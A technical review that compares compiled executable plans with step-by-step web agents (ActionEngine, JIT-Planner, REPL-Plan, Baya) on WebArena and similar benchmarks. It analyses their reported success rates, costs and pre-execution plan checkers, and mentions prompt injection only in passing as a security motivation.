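Python can count posts and compare their scores, but no simple rule can determine whether a post recommends exactly one book. A post may name ten books and recommend one, or recommend "anything by" a certain author. For such questions, the program can call a quarantined model, which has no tools and can return only a value of a declared form.

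In the "books" program, the helper function `classify_posts` makes this call and asks for an answer in JSON, a common text format for data:

```
{"urls": ["url1", "url2"]}
```

In Piet and colleagues' design, the runtime checks each answer against a schema before binding it to a variable. Here the schema would require a field called `urls` containing a list of strings. If the model answers in a sentence instead, the runtime rejects the answer and the variable has no value, so the program needs a branch for this case too. If the answer passes, the program treats it only as data, and the runtime never executes it, even if it looks like Python code.

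The schema for `urls` is rather loose. A model that copies an address with one wrong digit still returns a valid list, and the helper function, as printed, passes it on without comparing it with the posts that the program read. It would be better to ask for one true or false per post and let the program look up the addresses itself:

```
verdicts = ask_model(posts, schema=list[bool])
if len(verdicts) != len(posts):
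    raise ValueError("Expected one verdict per post")
urls = [p.url for p, v in zip(posts, verdicts) if v]
```

Although the model can no longer invent an address, it can still wrongly return "true" for a post that recommends three books, and no schema will detect that error. One of ActionEngine's shopping tasks was to list the reviewers who mentioned that a pair of headphones had small ear cups. ActionEngine returned four names in the right form but missed a fifth reviewer, who had made the same complaint indirectly.

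Sometimes a single such value determines what the program does. Piet and colleagues describe a program that asks a model whether a proposed code change is valid and approves the change if the answer is "true". Both "true" and "false" satisfy the schema, and both lead to a branch that someone has reviewed, but a wrong "true" lets a bad change through. The model may make a mistake, or whoever wrote the change may have included text to mislead it. The answer can also vary between runs, so a program with model calls may take different branches even if the website hasn't changed.

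Piet and colleagues estimated how many tasks need such calls. Six annotators went through WebArena and considered whether someone with a complete interface could write each task's program in advance. They judged that 19% of the tasks need a model at run time. The share was 9% for GitLab and 18% for the forum but 91% for Wikipedia, where the program usually has to extract the answer from running text. These figures are judgements about the tasks, not results of runs, and the totals count two-site tasks twice.

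The 19% may be somewhat too high. One of the annotators' examples is a map task that refers to the city of the Liberty Bell, which requires background knowledge to identify as Philadelphia. But the model could supply that knowledge when it writes the program, by putting "Philadelphia" in the code. Only tasks that depend on text from the live page, such as reviews or posts, require a call during the run.

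Calling the model inside a loop can also bring back much of the cost of a step-by-step agent. ActionEngine's program avoided this when finding the cheapest shoe storage for at least 12 pairs. It read all product names and prices at once and sent them to the model in a single call. The step-by-step agent opened the products one at a time, missed some and gave a wrong answer.

### REPL-Plan

In *Interactive and Expressive Code-Augmented Planning with Large Language Models*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the best-developed argument against plans made of code alone. They raise three objections. First, some parts of a task need what they call soft reasoning, such as choosing the product that best matches a request. Second, to write a complete program, the model must foresee every possible result of every function. Third, even skilled programmers rarely get code right at the first attempt.

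The REPL-Plan system lets a model work the way people use a Python notebook. In a read-eval-print loop (REPL), the model writes code, the interpreter runs it and shows the output, and the model continues from there. The model can also call a function that doesn't exist yet. The system then opens a separate notebook where the model works on only that part of the task, fetching the inputs with `get_args()` and returning a result with `answer()`.

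In one run on WebShop, a simulated online shop, the task was to buy a noise-cancelling USB microphone of the brand Cosycost for less than $70. Python code looped over three products and called `check_requirements` for each. The model evaluated each call itself, without a coded rule. In its notebook, it read the product page, went through the three requirements in comments and returned the number that the product met, which was 3 for the first product and 1 for each of the others. The Python code then picked the product with the highest number.

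REPL-Plan outperformed a ReAct agent on tasks with many similar items. Liu and colleagues tested both on five live shopping sites, with one task per site, such as adding every keyboard with Cherry switches to the cart. With GPT-4o mini, REPL-Plan reached 39.6% of a human expert's score, and the ReAct agent reached 17.6%. On simpler tasks, where any laptop or backpack would do, both reached 86.7%. The sample is small (five tasks of each kind, with three attempts each), and the model and the sites' layouts are now out of date.

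The separate notebooks seem to matter a lot. On a sample of 25 WebShop tasks, REPL-Plan solved 13 with GPT-3.5, but only 6 when the model had to do everything in one notebook, where the history became too long. However, none of these experiments removes only the soft reasoning, so the claim that pure code handles ambiguous text badly is plausible but not directly tested.

The keyboard task also shows how far ordinary code can contain a model's mistakes. The main loop got each product's link number from a child notebook and skipped the product if the answer was `None`. Once, the model made up a number, which passed the check for `None`, and the program clicked the wrong element. The loop then went on to the next product, while the ReAct agent on the same task kept returning to a keyboard it had already examined. The wrong click did no harm here, but on another page the made-up number could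 have matched a purchase button.

REPL-Plan has the model write new code after reading each page, so it is not an executable plan. Some of its functions would still fit into one. `matches_description`, which judges whether a keyboard has Cherry switches, could become a quarantined call because it only has to return true or false. A fixed program would need a ready-made search operation in place of `search_on_website`, because the model chooses clicks and keystrokes inside that function.

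## Do compiled plans succeed more often than step-by-step agents?

The usual argument for executable plans starts from compounding errors. If a step-by-step agent makes *n* decisions and gets each one right with probability *p*, it gets all of them right with probability *p*ⁿ. At 97% per decision, it completes a 20-decision task only 0.97²⁰ ≈ 54% of the time. Piet and colleagues add that an early mistake makes later ones more likely, because a wrong click changes the page the agent uses to make its next decision.

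The calculation assumes that decisions fail independently and that the agent never recovers. If the errors cluster in a few hard tasks, more tasks succeed. In the extreme case, the agent gets every decision wrong in 3% of tasks and none wrong in the rest, so it completes 97% of all tasks. An agent that looks at the page after every step can also notice that it has opened the wrong product and go back. If it corrects half of its mistakes, the success rate rises from 54% to 0.985²⁰ ≈ 74%.

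An executable plan removes the repeated decisions, but the model still has to choose the right operations and inputs. It chooses them together, using the list of operations. Every operation then has to work on the website. If the plan is right with probability *w* and each of its *m* operations works with probability *q*, the task succeeds with probability *w* · *q*ᵐ. With 20 operations that each work 97% of the time, even a perfect plan would succeed only 54% of the time, the same rate as the step-by-step agent.

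The advantage is that a developer can test an operation in advance and repair it once for all later tasks. If operations work 99.9% of the time and 95% of programs are right, the success rate is about 93%. The argument for compiling therefore depends heavily on having good operations. This makes it hard to tell from a comparison of two complete systems whether compiling or the quality of the operations made the difference.

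### ActionEngine on WebArena

Zhong and colleagues tested ActionEngine on 655 WebArena tasks against two step-by-step agents: AgentOccam, a published research agent, and Claude Code, which controlled the browser through Playwright commands. All three used Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives the share of tasks completed and the average time per task.

| Site | Tasks | AgentOccam | Claude Code | ActionEngine |
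| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forum | 106 | 76.2% (536 s) | 92.4% (59 s) | 95.0% (18 s) |
| Shop | 187 | 42.7% (363 s) | 79.7% (97 s) | 87.0% (28 s) |
| Store administration | 182 | 58.4% (1,665 s) | 74.2% (101 s) | 95.3% (31 s) |
| GitLab | 180 | 58.3% (499 s) | 89.0% (79 s) | 89.0% (28 s) |
| All | 655 | 56.8% (787 s) | 82.7% (87 s) | 91.2% (27 s) |

ActionEngine's 8.5-point lead over Claude Code amounts to about 55 of the 655 tasks, and roughly 38 of those 55 come from the store's administration panel. The lead is only about three tasks on the forum, and there is no difference on GitLab. Chance is unlikely to explain the overall lead across this many tasks, but tasks from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, so the effective sample is smaller than 655.

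The administration panel has long forms and tables with filters that persist, so doing steps in the wrong order can cause errors. One task was to update the description of a product, the Antonia Racer Tank, with positive reviews from users. ActionEngine's program read the reviews first and then opened the product's form. Claude Code opened the product first, then left to fetch the reviews. When it returned to the list of products, an earlier search filter was still applied, and it could no longer find the product. Piet and colleagues describe this kind of compounding error.

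The two step-by-step agents, Claude Code and AgentOccam, differ by 26 points, three times the gap between Claude Code and ActionEngine. A comparison with AgentOccam alone would have given ActionEngine a 34-point lead. Any measured lead of executable plans over step-by-step agents therefore depends a lot on which step-by-step agent the researchers chose.

The average cost per task was $0.05 for ActionEngine, $0.34 for AgentOccam and $0.40 for Claude Code. Much of ActionEngine's saving comes from prompt caching, in which the provider charges less for text that it has recently processed. Zhong and colleagues arrange their prompts so that tasks on the same site share most of the text. Without caching, ActionEngine costs $0.16 per task, and Claude Code costs 2.5 times as much instead of eight times. Someone who gives the agent a task every few days would probably pay close to $0.16, because providers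 don't keep the text for that long. Claude Code's caching would still work, since it reuses text within a single task.

### How much the refined map matters

ActionEngine achieved the 91.2% after a round of practice. Before the test, Zhong and colleagues had it run one task for each WebArena template, and a repair component corrected any mistakes in the map that these runs exposed. The practice tasks used different values from the test tasks, so ActionEngine might practise counting comments on one forum and then be tested on counting them on another.

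At WebArena's average of 3.4 tasks per template, this comes to roughly 190 practice tasks. The break-even point of 39 to 101 tasks accounts only for the crawl, not these practice tasks.

Zhong and colleagues did not let the repair component add shortcuts for particular tasks. Most repairs replaced locators that failed to trigger the page's scripts, made the program wait until a table had reloaded, or added facts to a description, for example that saving a form leaves the browser on the same page. These changes would help anyone automating the site, but the practice tasks focused the repairs on exactly the operations the test would need.

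Using the crawler's unrefined map, ActionEngine completed 73.1% of the tasks, almost ten percentage points less than Claude Code. Nearly all of this gap comes from GitLab, where ActionEngine completed 55.0% of the tasks with the unrefined map and 89.0% with the refined one. On the other three sites combined, ActionEngine with the unrefined map and Claude Code both completed about 80%.

The refinement raised the overall success rate by 18 points, more than twice ActionEngine's final lead over Claude Code. The model, tasks and compilation method stayed the same, so the gain came from better operations and descriptions.

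For a new kind of task on a freshly crawled website, 73% is probably a better guide than 91%. It may be somewhat too low, because Zhong and colleagues switched off the repair component during the test and gave each program a single attempt. In ordinary use, ActionEngine would fall back on working step by step after a failure, which would complete some of the failed tasks but use more model calls. Claude Code, however, had no practice. A fairer comparison would have let it work through the same practice tasks and keep notes.

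WebArena's evaluator can reject a correct answer because of its format, so Zhong and colleagues reviewed the failed tasks of all three systems by hand, using the same criteria, and counted such answers as successes. Agents with more failures had more results that could be changed to successes. Because the review covered only failures, it could raise a score but not lower it for wrong answers that the evaluator had accepted. The results are therefore comparable with each other but not with WebArena scores from elsewhere.

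### Agent JIT compilation

Winston and colleagues (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) better separate the effect of named operations from the effect of compiling. They tested two versions of an agent called Browser-Use, both of which work step by step. The plain version clicks and types. The other can also call "cached tools", which are named operations that a model wrote from recordings of earlier runs. Their own JIT-Planner uses the same tools in a program that it writes in advance.

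Winston and colleagues tested three models on 37 tasks, running each task three times per model. The tasks were on five sites: REAL's copies of DoorDash, Gmail and Amazon, and WebArena's GitLab and forum.

| Model | Plain Browser-Use | Browser-Use with cached tools | JIT-Planner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 61% (150 s) | 88% (105 s) | 90% (15 s) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% (100 s) | 81% (69 s) | 94% (7 s) |
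| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77% (116 s) | 86% (66 s) | 97% (13 s) |
| Average | 66% (122 s) | 85% (80 s) | 94% (12 s) |

JIT-Planner was 28 points more accurate than plain Browser-Use and 10.4 times faster. Giving the step-by-step agent JIT-Planner's tools accounts for about 19 of the 28 points, and compiling adds the other 9. Compiling accounts for most of the speedup, however. The tools save about a third of the time, and compiling makes the agent almost seven times faster again because it no longer waits for the model at every step.

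The gains of 19 points from the tools and 9 from compiling are averages, and the models differed considerably. With GPT-4.1, the tools added 27 points and compiling only 2, while with Gemini 2.5 Pro, compiling added slightly more than the tools. Winston and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 34 points for the total gain but none for the part due to compiling. Treating the 111 task-model combinations as independent results gives an interval of about 1 to 17 points for that part. The effect of compiling is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

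The 9-point difference also reflects more than the switch to a program. For each task, JIT-Planner collects 32 programs that pass a check of their operations and runs the one with the lowest estimated cost. The step-by-step agent gets one attempt and no such check. The average times do not reflect the computation needed to write the extra programs, because the model writes them in parallel.

Another reason for caution is that Winston and colleagues wrote 18 of the 37 tasks themselves, partly to test a separate component that runs tasks in parallel. They also don't say which tasks produced the recordings behind the cached tools. If the test tasks were among them, the tools would fit the test unusually well and inflate the results of both agents that use them.

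The same data can be used to test the argument from compounding errors. Winston and colleagues sorted the tasks by the number of steps Browser-Use needed, which averaged 3.6 for the short tasks and about 16 for the nine longest. Plain Browser-Use completed 73% of the short tasks and 62% of the long ones. If each step failed independently at the same rate, it would have completed only about a quarter of the long tasks. Its mistakes must therefore cluster in certain tasks, or it must often recover from them. JIT-Planner's lead over Browser-Use was also similar for short and long tasks, at about 25 and 27 points.

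The results support the argument better when both agents have the tools. JIT-Planner led by 10 points on short tasks (98% against 88%), was about equal on medium ones, and led by 19 points on the longest (89% against 70%). With only nine long tasks, this is weak evidence, but it is what we would expect if repeated decisions still cause errors after individual clicks have become reliable.

### A stronger model with the same tools

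Winston and colleagues also gave the cached tools to GPT-5.4, a newer model trained to use computers, and let it work step by step on the 27 REAL tasks. GPT-5.4 and JIT-Planner both averaged 95% accuracy over the three sites, but GPT-5.4 took 1.5 to 2.4 times as long, depending on task length and the number of items involved.

The number of items also affected which of the two was more accurate. On tasks with up to four items, GPT-5.4 succeeded in every run and JIT-Planner in 90%. On the seven tasks with five or more items, such as finding out how many of five restaurants have fewer than 20 reviews, JIT-Planner succeeded in every run and GPT-5.4 in 81%. A loop in a program runs the same code for each restaurant, whereas a step-by-step agent has to keep track of which restaurants it has already visited. The sample is small, but REPL-Plan had its largest advantage on the same kind of task.

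JIT-Planner used older and weaker models here, so the comparison changes both the model and the method. It shows that a strong model with good tools can match the accuracy of a weaker model's programs on these tasks, but it doesn't measure how much GPT-5.4 would gain from compiling. A success rate of 95% on 27 tasks also leaves little room for a gain.

On *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a newer and harder benchmark, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol each completed 62.3% of the tasks within 50 steps. Because these scores leave more room for improvement, comparing compiled plans with step-by-step agents on this benchmark would be much more informative, particularly if both agents had the same operations.

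### Baya

The closest thing to a replication is *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* by Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), several of whom had already argued for executable plans in the paper by Piet and colleagues. Their agent, Baya, differs from both ActionEngine and JIT-Planner, so the study tests the general idea of executable plans rather than either system.

For each website, Chow and colleagues wrote browser operations by hand to cover what the site's own API lacked. A coding agent of the kind Piet and colleagues had proposed then writes the program and tests it before the run. If the program fails on the website, the agent receives a restricted error report, without any content from the website, and tries to repair the program.

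Chow and colleagues tested Baya on 581 tasks from WebArena Verified, together with a step-by-step agent that only had a browser and one that could also use APIs. Their results have the same structure as those of Winston and colleagues:

| Study | Step by step, browser only | Step by step, with operations | Executable plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winston and colleagues, 37 tasks | 66% (122 s) | 85% (80 s) | 94% (12 s) |
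| Chow and colleagues, 581 tasks | 55.1% (60 s) | 66.7% (87 s) | 77.8% (327 s) |

Moving from the browser to operations adds 19 points in one study and about 12 in the other. Moving from step-by-step work to a program then adds 9 and 11 points, respectively. Baya had the highest overall success rate with each of the three models that Chow and colleagues tried, and their sample is much larger than the other study's, so it is now fairly likely that something about compiling improves success. But in both studies the agent with the program also gets extra help: JIT-Planner chooses among many checked programs, and Baya tests its programs and repairs them after a failure. Neither study measures how well a single untested program would do.

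The evidence that good operations help is stronger. They raised the success rate of step-by-step agents in both studies, and in ActionEngine, repairing the operations turned a lower success rate than Claude Code's into a higher one. A developer who already has a step-by-step agent could therefore get much of the gain in success rate by giving it well-described operations. The agent would still choose its next action after reading the page, so it would remain vulnerable to prompt injection.

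Executable plans can also be slow. Baya took 327 seconds per task, almost four times as long as the step-by-step agent with APIs. JIT-Planner and ActionEngine get a program directly from a model, while Baya uses a coding agent to search, write, test and repair. On these figures, executable plans save time by avoiding model calls, and they lose that advantage if the agent makes the calls before the run instead.

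Piet and colleagues judged that someone with complete interfaces could write a program in advance for every WebArena task. Baya, using an interface that Chow and colleagues built for these sites, completed 77.8% of them. Even when a suitable program exists for a task, a model may be unable to write it.

### The study of 794 trajectories

To study how agents reach their results, Shahnovsky and Dror completed 794 WebArena tasks themselves and recorded every step. They used these records to judge WebArena's own step-by-step agent and a "full-plan-in-advance" agent they had built for the study, both running on GPT-4o mini.

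In this second agent, the model writes a numbered list of steps after seeing only the first page. The software includes the list in every later prompt, but the model still picks each action based on the current page. Despite the agent's name, its plan is prose and not an executable program, so the study provides little evidence about compiled programs. It does show what happens when a model plans without a map of the website.

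| Measure | What it counts | Step by step | With plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step success | Share of the human's steps that the agent also carried out | 82% | 58% |
| Recovery | Share of departures from the human's path after which the agent got back to it | 36% | 31% |
| Repetitiveness | Share of actions that did not repeat the previous one | 79% | 81% |
| Element accuracy | Share of steps in which the agent did what it had just announced | 82% | 89% |
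| Partial success | Share of the required items in answers that need several | 22% | 12% |

Since the human and the agent may describe the same click differently, a language model decides whether two steps match. For example, if the human clicks "Products", "Electronics" and "Smartphones", and the agent clicks "About Us" before making the same three clicks, its step success and recovery rate are both 100%.

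The agent with the plan missed many more of the human's steps. One task was to find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The human selected "Foot" in a menu before requesting the first route. The plan left out this step, probably because the model had not seen that the map showed only one mode of travel at a time. ActionEngine's map is meant to supply such facts.

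The recovery rate is the closest measurement here of what is left out of the argument from compounding errors. Even a weak model got back to the human's path after about a third of its departures. However, a departure is not always a mistake. An agent that takes a different but equally good route gets a low score for step success, and so would a program that calls the website's API instead of clicking. Element accuracy would be close to 100% for any executable plan, because the runtime performs exactly what the program states.

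The success rates that Shahnovsky and Dror report are unreliable. The overall rates are 38.41% for the step-by-step agent and 36.29% for the one with the plan, but neither agent exceeds 13% on any individual site, and an overall rate cannot be higher than the highest site rate. The site rates add up to 39.4% and 38.3%, so the overall figures may be sums of the site rates rather than averages. In that case, both agents completed about 8% of the tasks. Either way, the two agents' results are too close to favour one method.

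### Repeated runs and live websites

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent is consistent. An agent that succeeds in 94% of all runs might always succeed on 94% of tasks and always fail on the rest, or it might succeed 94% of the time on every task. In the first case, it would complete 94% of tasks three times in a row, but in the second it would complete only about 83% (0.94³). The first kind of agent is much better for someone who orders the same groceries every week, because they soon find out whether it can do the job.

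Winston and colleagues ran every task three times but report only the averages, and Zhong and colleagues count one attempt per task, so neither study reports how much results vary between runs. In principle, a program should behave more consistently than a step-by-step agent, as long as it makes no model calls and the website stays the same. But the model may write a different program each time. In the tests of JIT-Planner, programs written for the same tasks took 12 seconds on average when they had the lowest estimated cost and 62 seconds when they had the highest. For consistent results, a system would have to save a program that worked and reuse it, as SkillCache does for tasks outside the web.

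ActionEngine, JIT-Planner and Baya all ran on copies of websites, while *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) used live ones. It gave step-by-step agents 104 tasks from the Mind2Web-Live benchmark, along with plans based on human experts' notes, with about three subgoals per task. The best of three small models, GPT-5 nano, succeeded on 36.4% of tasks. It reached every subgoal in 38.5% of the plans, using about seven actions per task. If the actions had failed independently, each would have succeeded about 87% of the time, far below the 97% in the example at the start.

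Aghzal and colleagues conclude that carrying out a plan is harder for these models than making one. About a third of GPT-5 nano's actions changed nothing on the page, and about a third of its attempts to go directly to a web address led to pages that did not exist. Named operations would do this work instead of the model, so they could help even more on live sites than on WebArena. But someone would have to update the operations as the sites change, and Aghzal and colleagues did not test compiled programs.

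In the same study, a single round of replanning after the agent had explored the site clearly improved the success rate. The revised plans were less like the human ones but easier to carry out. An executable plan cannot be revised in this way unless its fallback writes a new program.

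## What do checks before execution catch, and what do they miss?

An executable plan is complete before it runs on the website, so software can check it for mistakes before they cause harm. With a step-by-step agent, there is little to check in advance because the model has not yet chosen the later actions.

How many mistakes a check can find depends on the information it uses. A parser checks only the code's grammar. A type checker also uses the declared inputs and outputs of each operation. Stronger checks use the page an operation works on, the facts it requires, and rules for the whole program.

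Suppose the task is to order two pairs of headphones. In this table, each check rejects the program that the check above it accepts:

| Check | Rejects | Accepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Syntax | `add_to_cart(headphones, 2` | `add_to_cart(headphones, "two")` |
| Types | `add_to_cart(headphones, "two")` | `add_to_cart(headphones, 2)`, then `read_sales_report()` |
| Reachability | `add_to_cart(headphones, 2)`, then `read_sales_report()` | `place_order()`, then `add_to_cart(headphones, 2)` |
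| Order of operations | `place_order()`, then `add_to_cart(headphones, 2)` | A loop that adds the headphones and places the order ten times |
| Policy | A loop that adds the headphones and places the order ten times | `add_to_cart(headphone_case, 2)`, then `place_order()` |

A syntax check finds errors such as a missing bracket, and a type check finds errors such as text where an operation needs a whole number. With a list of all operations, a type checker can also reject calls to operations that don't exist. In the WebArena test, ActionEngine correctly reported seven tasks as impossible, such as changing the delivery address of an order that the customer has already placed. If the model had instead made up an operation for changing the address, a check against the list would have caught it.

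The sales report is in the store's administration panel, which no page of the shop links to, so the reachability check rejects the program that tries to read it. The order check knows that `place_order` needs something in the cart. The policy here is a limit of one order per task, and to enforce it, the checker has to follow every path through the program. If the number of rounds in a loop depends on a list on the page, the checker can't count the orders in advance. It then has to reject every program that places orders inside such a loop. (Some type systems also track which files or accounts the code may use, which helps to confine it.)

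None of the five checks rejects the last program, which orders two headphone cases. It would be a correct program for a customer who wanted two cases.

### A protocol for describing operations

To check the order of operations, JIT-Planner needs a description of each one in a fixed format. Winston and colleagues call this format an invariant-enforcing tool protocol. Their full example is the operation `add_to_cart` on DashDish, REAL's copy of DoorDash:

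| Field | Meaning | Entry for `add_to_cart` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `input_schema` | Types of the inputs | `item_name` (text, required) and `customizations` (text) |
| `output_schema` | Types of the outputs | `success` (true or false, required), `item_added`, `cart_count` and `error` |
| `pre` | Facts that must hold before the operation | The page is a store page |
| `post` | Facts that hold afterwards | The page is a store page |
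| `pre_check` | Optional test just before the operation | The page contains the words "Full Menu" |
| `post_check` | Optional test just after it | `success` is true |
| `execute` | The code that does the work | About 50 lines that find the item, apply the customizations and click the button |

Before a program runs, the checker can use only the schemas `pre` and `post`. The functions `pre_check` and `post_check` need a result or a live page to inspect, so they can only stop a mistaken run once it has started. The planner's check relies on `post` instead of analysing `execute`.

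The `post` entry for `add_to_cart` doesn't mention the cart. The description only specifies that the operation starts and ends on a store page. A checkout operation therefore can't rely on a declared fact about the cart, and the empty-cart check from the table above would not work. In the published examples, the facts are mostly about which page is open, so the order check does little more than a reachability check.

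An optional field, `pre_tools`, lists the operations that should supply each input. For `add_to_cart`, the item's name should come from `list_menu_items`. Checking this could catch a program that makes up a dish's name. However, the code in JIT-Planner's prompt only records which operations the program has called. A check based on that record would show that the program had called `list_menu_items`, but not that the name came from its output.

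### Algorithm 1 on three plans

One of Winston and colleagues' 37 tasks was "What's the most expensive item from Petco?" Suppose that the two relevant operations have these conditions, slightly simplified:

```
goto_store(name)     pre: page = home    post: page = store
list_menu_items()    pre: page = store   post: page = store
```

The model might write three candidate plans, in which `ai_eval` is a call to a model:

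```
# Plan 1
goto_store("Petco")
items = list_menu_items()
result = ai_eval("Most expensive item in {items}", items=items)

# Plan 2
items = list_menu_items()
goto_store("Petco")
result = max(items, key=lambda i: i.price).name

# Plan 3
goto_store("Petco")
items = list_menu_items()
result = max(items, key=lambda i: i.price).name
```

Algorithm 1, the planner's checking procedure, tracks a set of facts *s* and a running cost as it goes through each plan. At each operation, it rejects the plan if *s* doesn't contain the precondition; otherwise it adds the postcondition to *s* and 0.1 to the cost. A model call adds 10 to the cost, and each loop around a call multiplies that call's cost by 10.

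All three plans start with *s* = {page = home}. In Plan 1, the precondition of `goto_store` holds in *s*, and the call adds "page = store", which `list_menu_items` requires. The plan is valid, with a cost of 0.1 + 0.1 + 10 = 10.2. Plan 2 fails on its first line because it tries to list the items before opening the store's page. Plan 3 is also valid, and its cost is only 0.2 because it needs no model call, so the planner runs it.

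As printed, the algorithm starts with an empty set and would therefore reject all three plans. The prompt in the appendix fills in the initial state, so the empty set is probably a simplification.

Choosing the cheapest valid plan can select a program that doesn't do the task. The one-line program `result = "Dog food"` calls no operation, so it violates no precondition and costs nothing. If the model included it among its candidates, it would be chosen over Plan 3. The check catches operations called in the wrong order, but it doesn't detect when a program leaves out operations the task needs.

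### Conditions as situations and as facts

Winston and colleagues allow two operations to be joined when postᵢ ⊆ preᵢ₊₁, meaning the postcondition of the first is contained in the precondition of the next. Algorithm 1 tests *s* ⊇ pre, where the precondition is contained in the state. Both are correct because the rule treats a condition as the set of states that satisfy it, while the algorithm treats it as the set of facts that must hold.

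In the rule post ⊆ pre, each condition stands for the set of situations in which it is true. "The store page is open and the cart holds one item" is true in fewer situations than "the store page is open", so the first set is contained in the second. The next operation is safe if it can start in every situation that the previous one may leave behind, which is the case when post is contained in pre.

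In the algorithm, a condition is a list of facts. Here the longer condition is the larger set:

{page = store, cart = 1} ⊇ {page = store}

Let ⟦F⟧ be the set of situations in which all the facts in F are true. Adding facts to F never enlarges this set, so F ⊇ G implies ⟦F⟧ ⊆ ⟦G⟧. Passing the algorithm's test therefore guarantees that the rule is satisfied.

A checker that applied the test post ⊆ pre to lists of facts, rather than sets of states, would be useless. An operation that promises nothing has an empty list of postconditions, which every list contains, so the checker would accept any operation after it.

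There are two smaller differences. The rule compares only neighbouring operations, while *s* also keeps facts from further back, such as a login at the start of the program. Winston and colleagues also allow conditions such as "home|store", which means either page, in the prompt for writing new operations. The fact "page = home" satisfies this condition but isn't identical to it, so a working checker has to match patterns and not just compare sets.

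### Facts that are no longer true

The printed algorithm adds facts to *s* but never removes any. After `goto_store`, the set contains both "page = home" and "page = store", although the tab can show only one page. The algorithm would therefore accept this plan:

```
goto_store("Petco")
items = list_menu_items()
stores = list_all_stores()     # needs page = home
```

The last line fails on the website because the store page is still open. *s* has become a contradiction. No situation satisfies both facts, so *s* describes the empty set, which is contained in every precondition.

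The appendix shows a remedy in the prompt that JIT-Planner sends to the model, where the state is a Python dictionary and each operation updates it with `STATE[k] = v`. This replaces the old page with the new one, so a check of the plan above would fail on the last line. Winston and colleagues also describe a single current page when they explain why the planner rejected one of the real plans, so the actual checker probably replaces values too.

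Replacing values in the dictionary removes an outdated fact only if a postcondition includes a new value for it. Suppose the postcondition of `place_order` specifies that the confirmation page is open but leaves out the cart. The dictionary will still list the cart as full, and the checker will accept a second order from an empty cart. The writer of a postcondition therefore has to include everything the operation changes.

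Branches cause a different problem:

```
stores = list_all_stores()
if any(s.name == "Petco" for s in stores.items):
    goto_store("Petco")
items = list_menu_items()
```

If Petco isn't on the list, this program tries to read a menu on the home page. Algorithm 1 appears to go through all the blocks of the program with a single *s*, so "page = store" is still in the set at the last line and the algorithm accepts the plan. The dictionary doesn't help, because the last value written for the page is "store". Winston and colleagues give no rule for what happens where branches meet.

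A safe rule would keep only the facts that hold at the end of every branch. Here one branch ends on the store page and the other on the home page, so no fact about the current page would remain and the checker would reject the plan. This rule also rejects some harmless programs, such as one that puts `goto_store` and `list_menu_items` in separate `if` statements with the same condition, but the model can easily fix such a program by merging the two `if` statements.

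Loops need the same rule, since the start of a loop is also a place where two paths meet:

```
for store in stores.items[:3]:
    goto_store(store.name)
    items = list_menu_items()
```

A checker that visits each line once will miss an error that appears only when a loop repeats. For example, a loop may call `goto_store` from the home page and end on a store page, where `goto_store` is not available. The first round works, but the second fails. ActionEngine's linker checks that each round of a loop returns to the page where the next one must start.

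These gaps matter less if `pre_check` inspects the page during the run, because it would stop the program before it read the wrong menu. But the program may already have sent a message or placed an order by then. The loop is a plausible case, since many of Winston and colleagues' tasks visit several restaurants or products in turn.

### Valid plans and correct plans

Winston and colleagues measured how often models write a valid plan with and without the protocol, using 1,184 plans per model in each condition:

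| Model | Valid without protocol | Valid with protocol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.2% | 85.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.1% | 95.9% |

The 1,184 plans are presumably 32 for each of the 37 tasks, since 37 × 32 = 1,184. Plans for the same task tend to have the same faults, so the effective sample size is smaller than 1,184 and the reported *p*-values are too low. But all three models improved by more than ten points, so the effect is very likely real.

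The gain seems to come more from better documentation than from the checker. A model that can read what each operation requires will put operations in the right order in more of its plans. The checker then discards the 4% to 15% of plans that still break a rule.

Discarding an invalid plan does little harm because the model can write several at once. On a long research task, the protocol raised the chance that at least one of three plans from Gemini 2.5 Pro was valid from 88% to 100%. Winston and colleagues also compared eight parallel attempts with up to three successive ones, in which the model sees the error and tries again. Within 20 seconds, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a valid plan 92% of the time with parallel attempts and 68% with successive ones.

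"Valid" here means only that the plan passes the check. One real plan shows how little that can mean. It was for the task of counting how many of the first five restaurants under "Best near you" have fewer than 20 reviews. Slightly simplified, it began like this:

```
restaurants = list_all_stores()
best_near_you = [r for r in restaurants if r.rating is not None]
first_five = best_near_you[:5]
```

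Winston and colleagues class this plan as valid but slow, because it ends with an unnecessary model call. Its larger problem is that `best_near_you` contains every restaurant with a rating, and nothing in the code selects the "Best near you" section. A new restaurant without reviews probably has no rating, so the plan would leave out the restaurants it is supposed to count.

In a separate analysis, the protocol reduced the share of failed plans from 80% to 43%. *JIT Compiling Computer-Use Agents* (Winston, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the slides for the paper, presents the 80% as the general rate of "plan failures without structural guarantees". But in the table above, only 21% to 26% of plans failed without the protocol. The paper doesn't state which tasks or models the analysis covers. The tasks may have been harder. On the long research task, an 88% success rate within three attempts implies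 that about half of Gemini 2.5 Pro's single attempts failed, and weaker models could well have failed 80% of the time.

Still, in the analysis, the protocol mainly reduced failures from wrong order, as its design would lead one to expect. These fell from about 47 per 100 plans without the protocol to about 11 with it, or from 59% of failures to 25%. All other failures together stayed almost the same, at about 33 per 100 plans without the protocol and 32 with it.

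### ActionEngine's checks

The corresponding check in ActionEngine never found a fault, since every sketch by Claude Opus 4.6 was already connected. This partly reflects the model's ability, but the check is also easy to pass. Zhong and colleagues note that web applications have global navigation operations, such as a link to the dashboard, which are available from every page. If the dashboard leads to most other pages, a path exists between almost any two pages, so the check will reject few sketches.

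Zhong and colleagues call the compiled plan "type-safe" without defining the term, and the operation ReadPosts shows what ActionEngine's loose typing leaves unchecked. In the map's sample output, the text for one post ends with these lines:

```
185 comments
965
```

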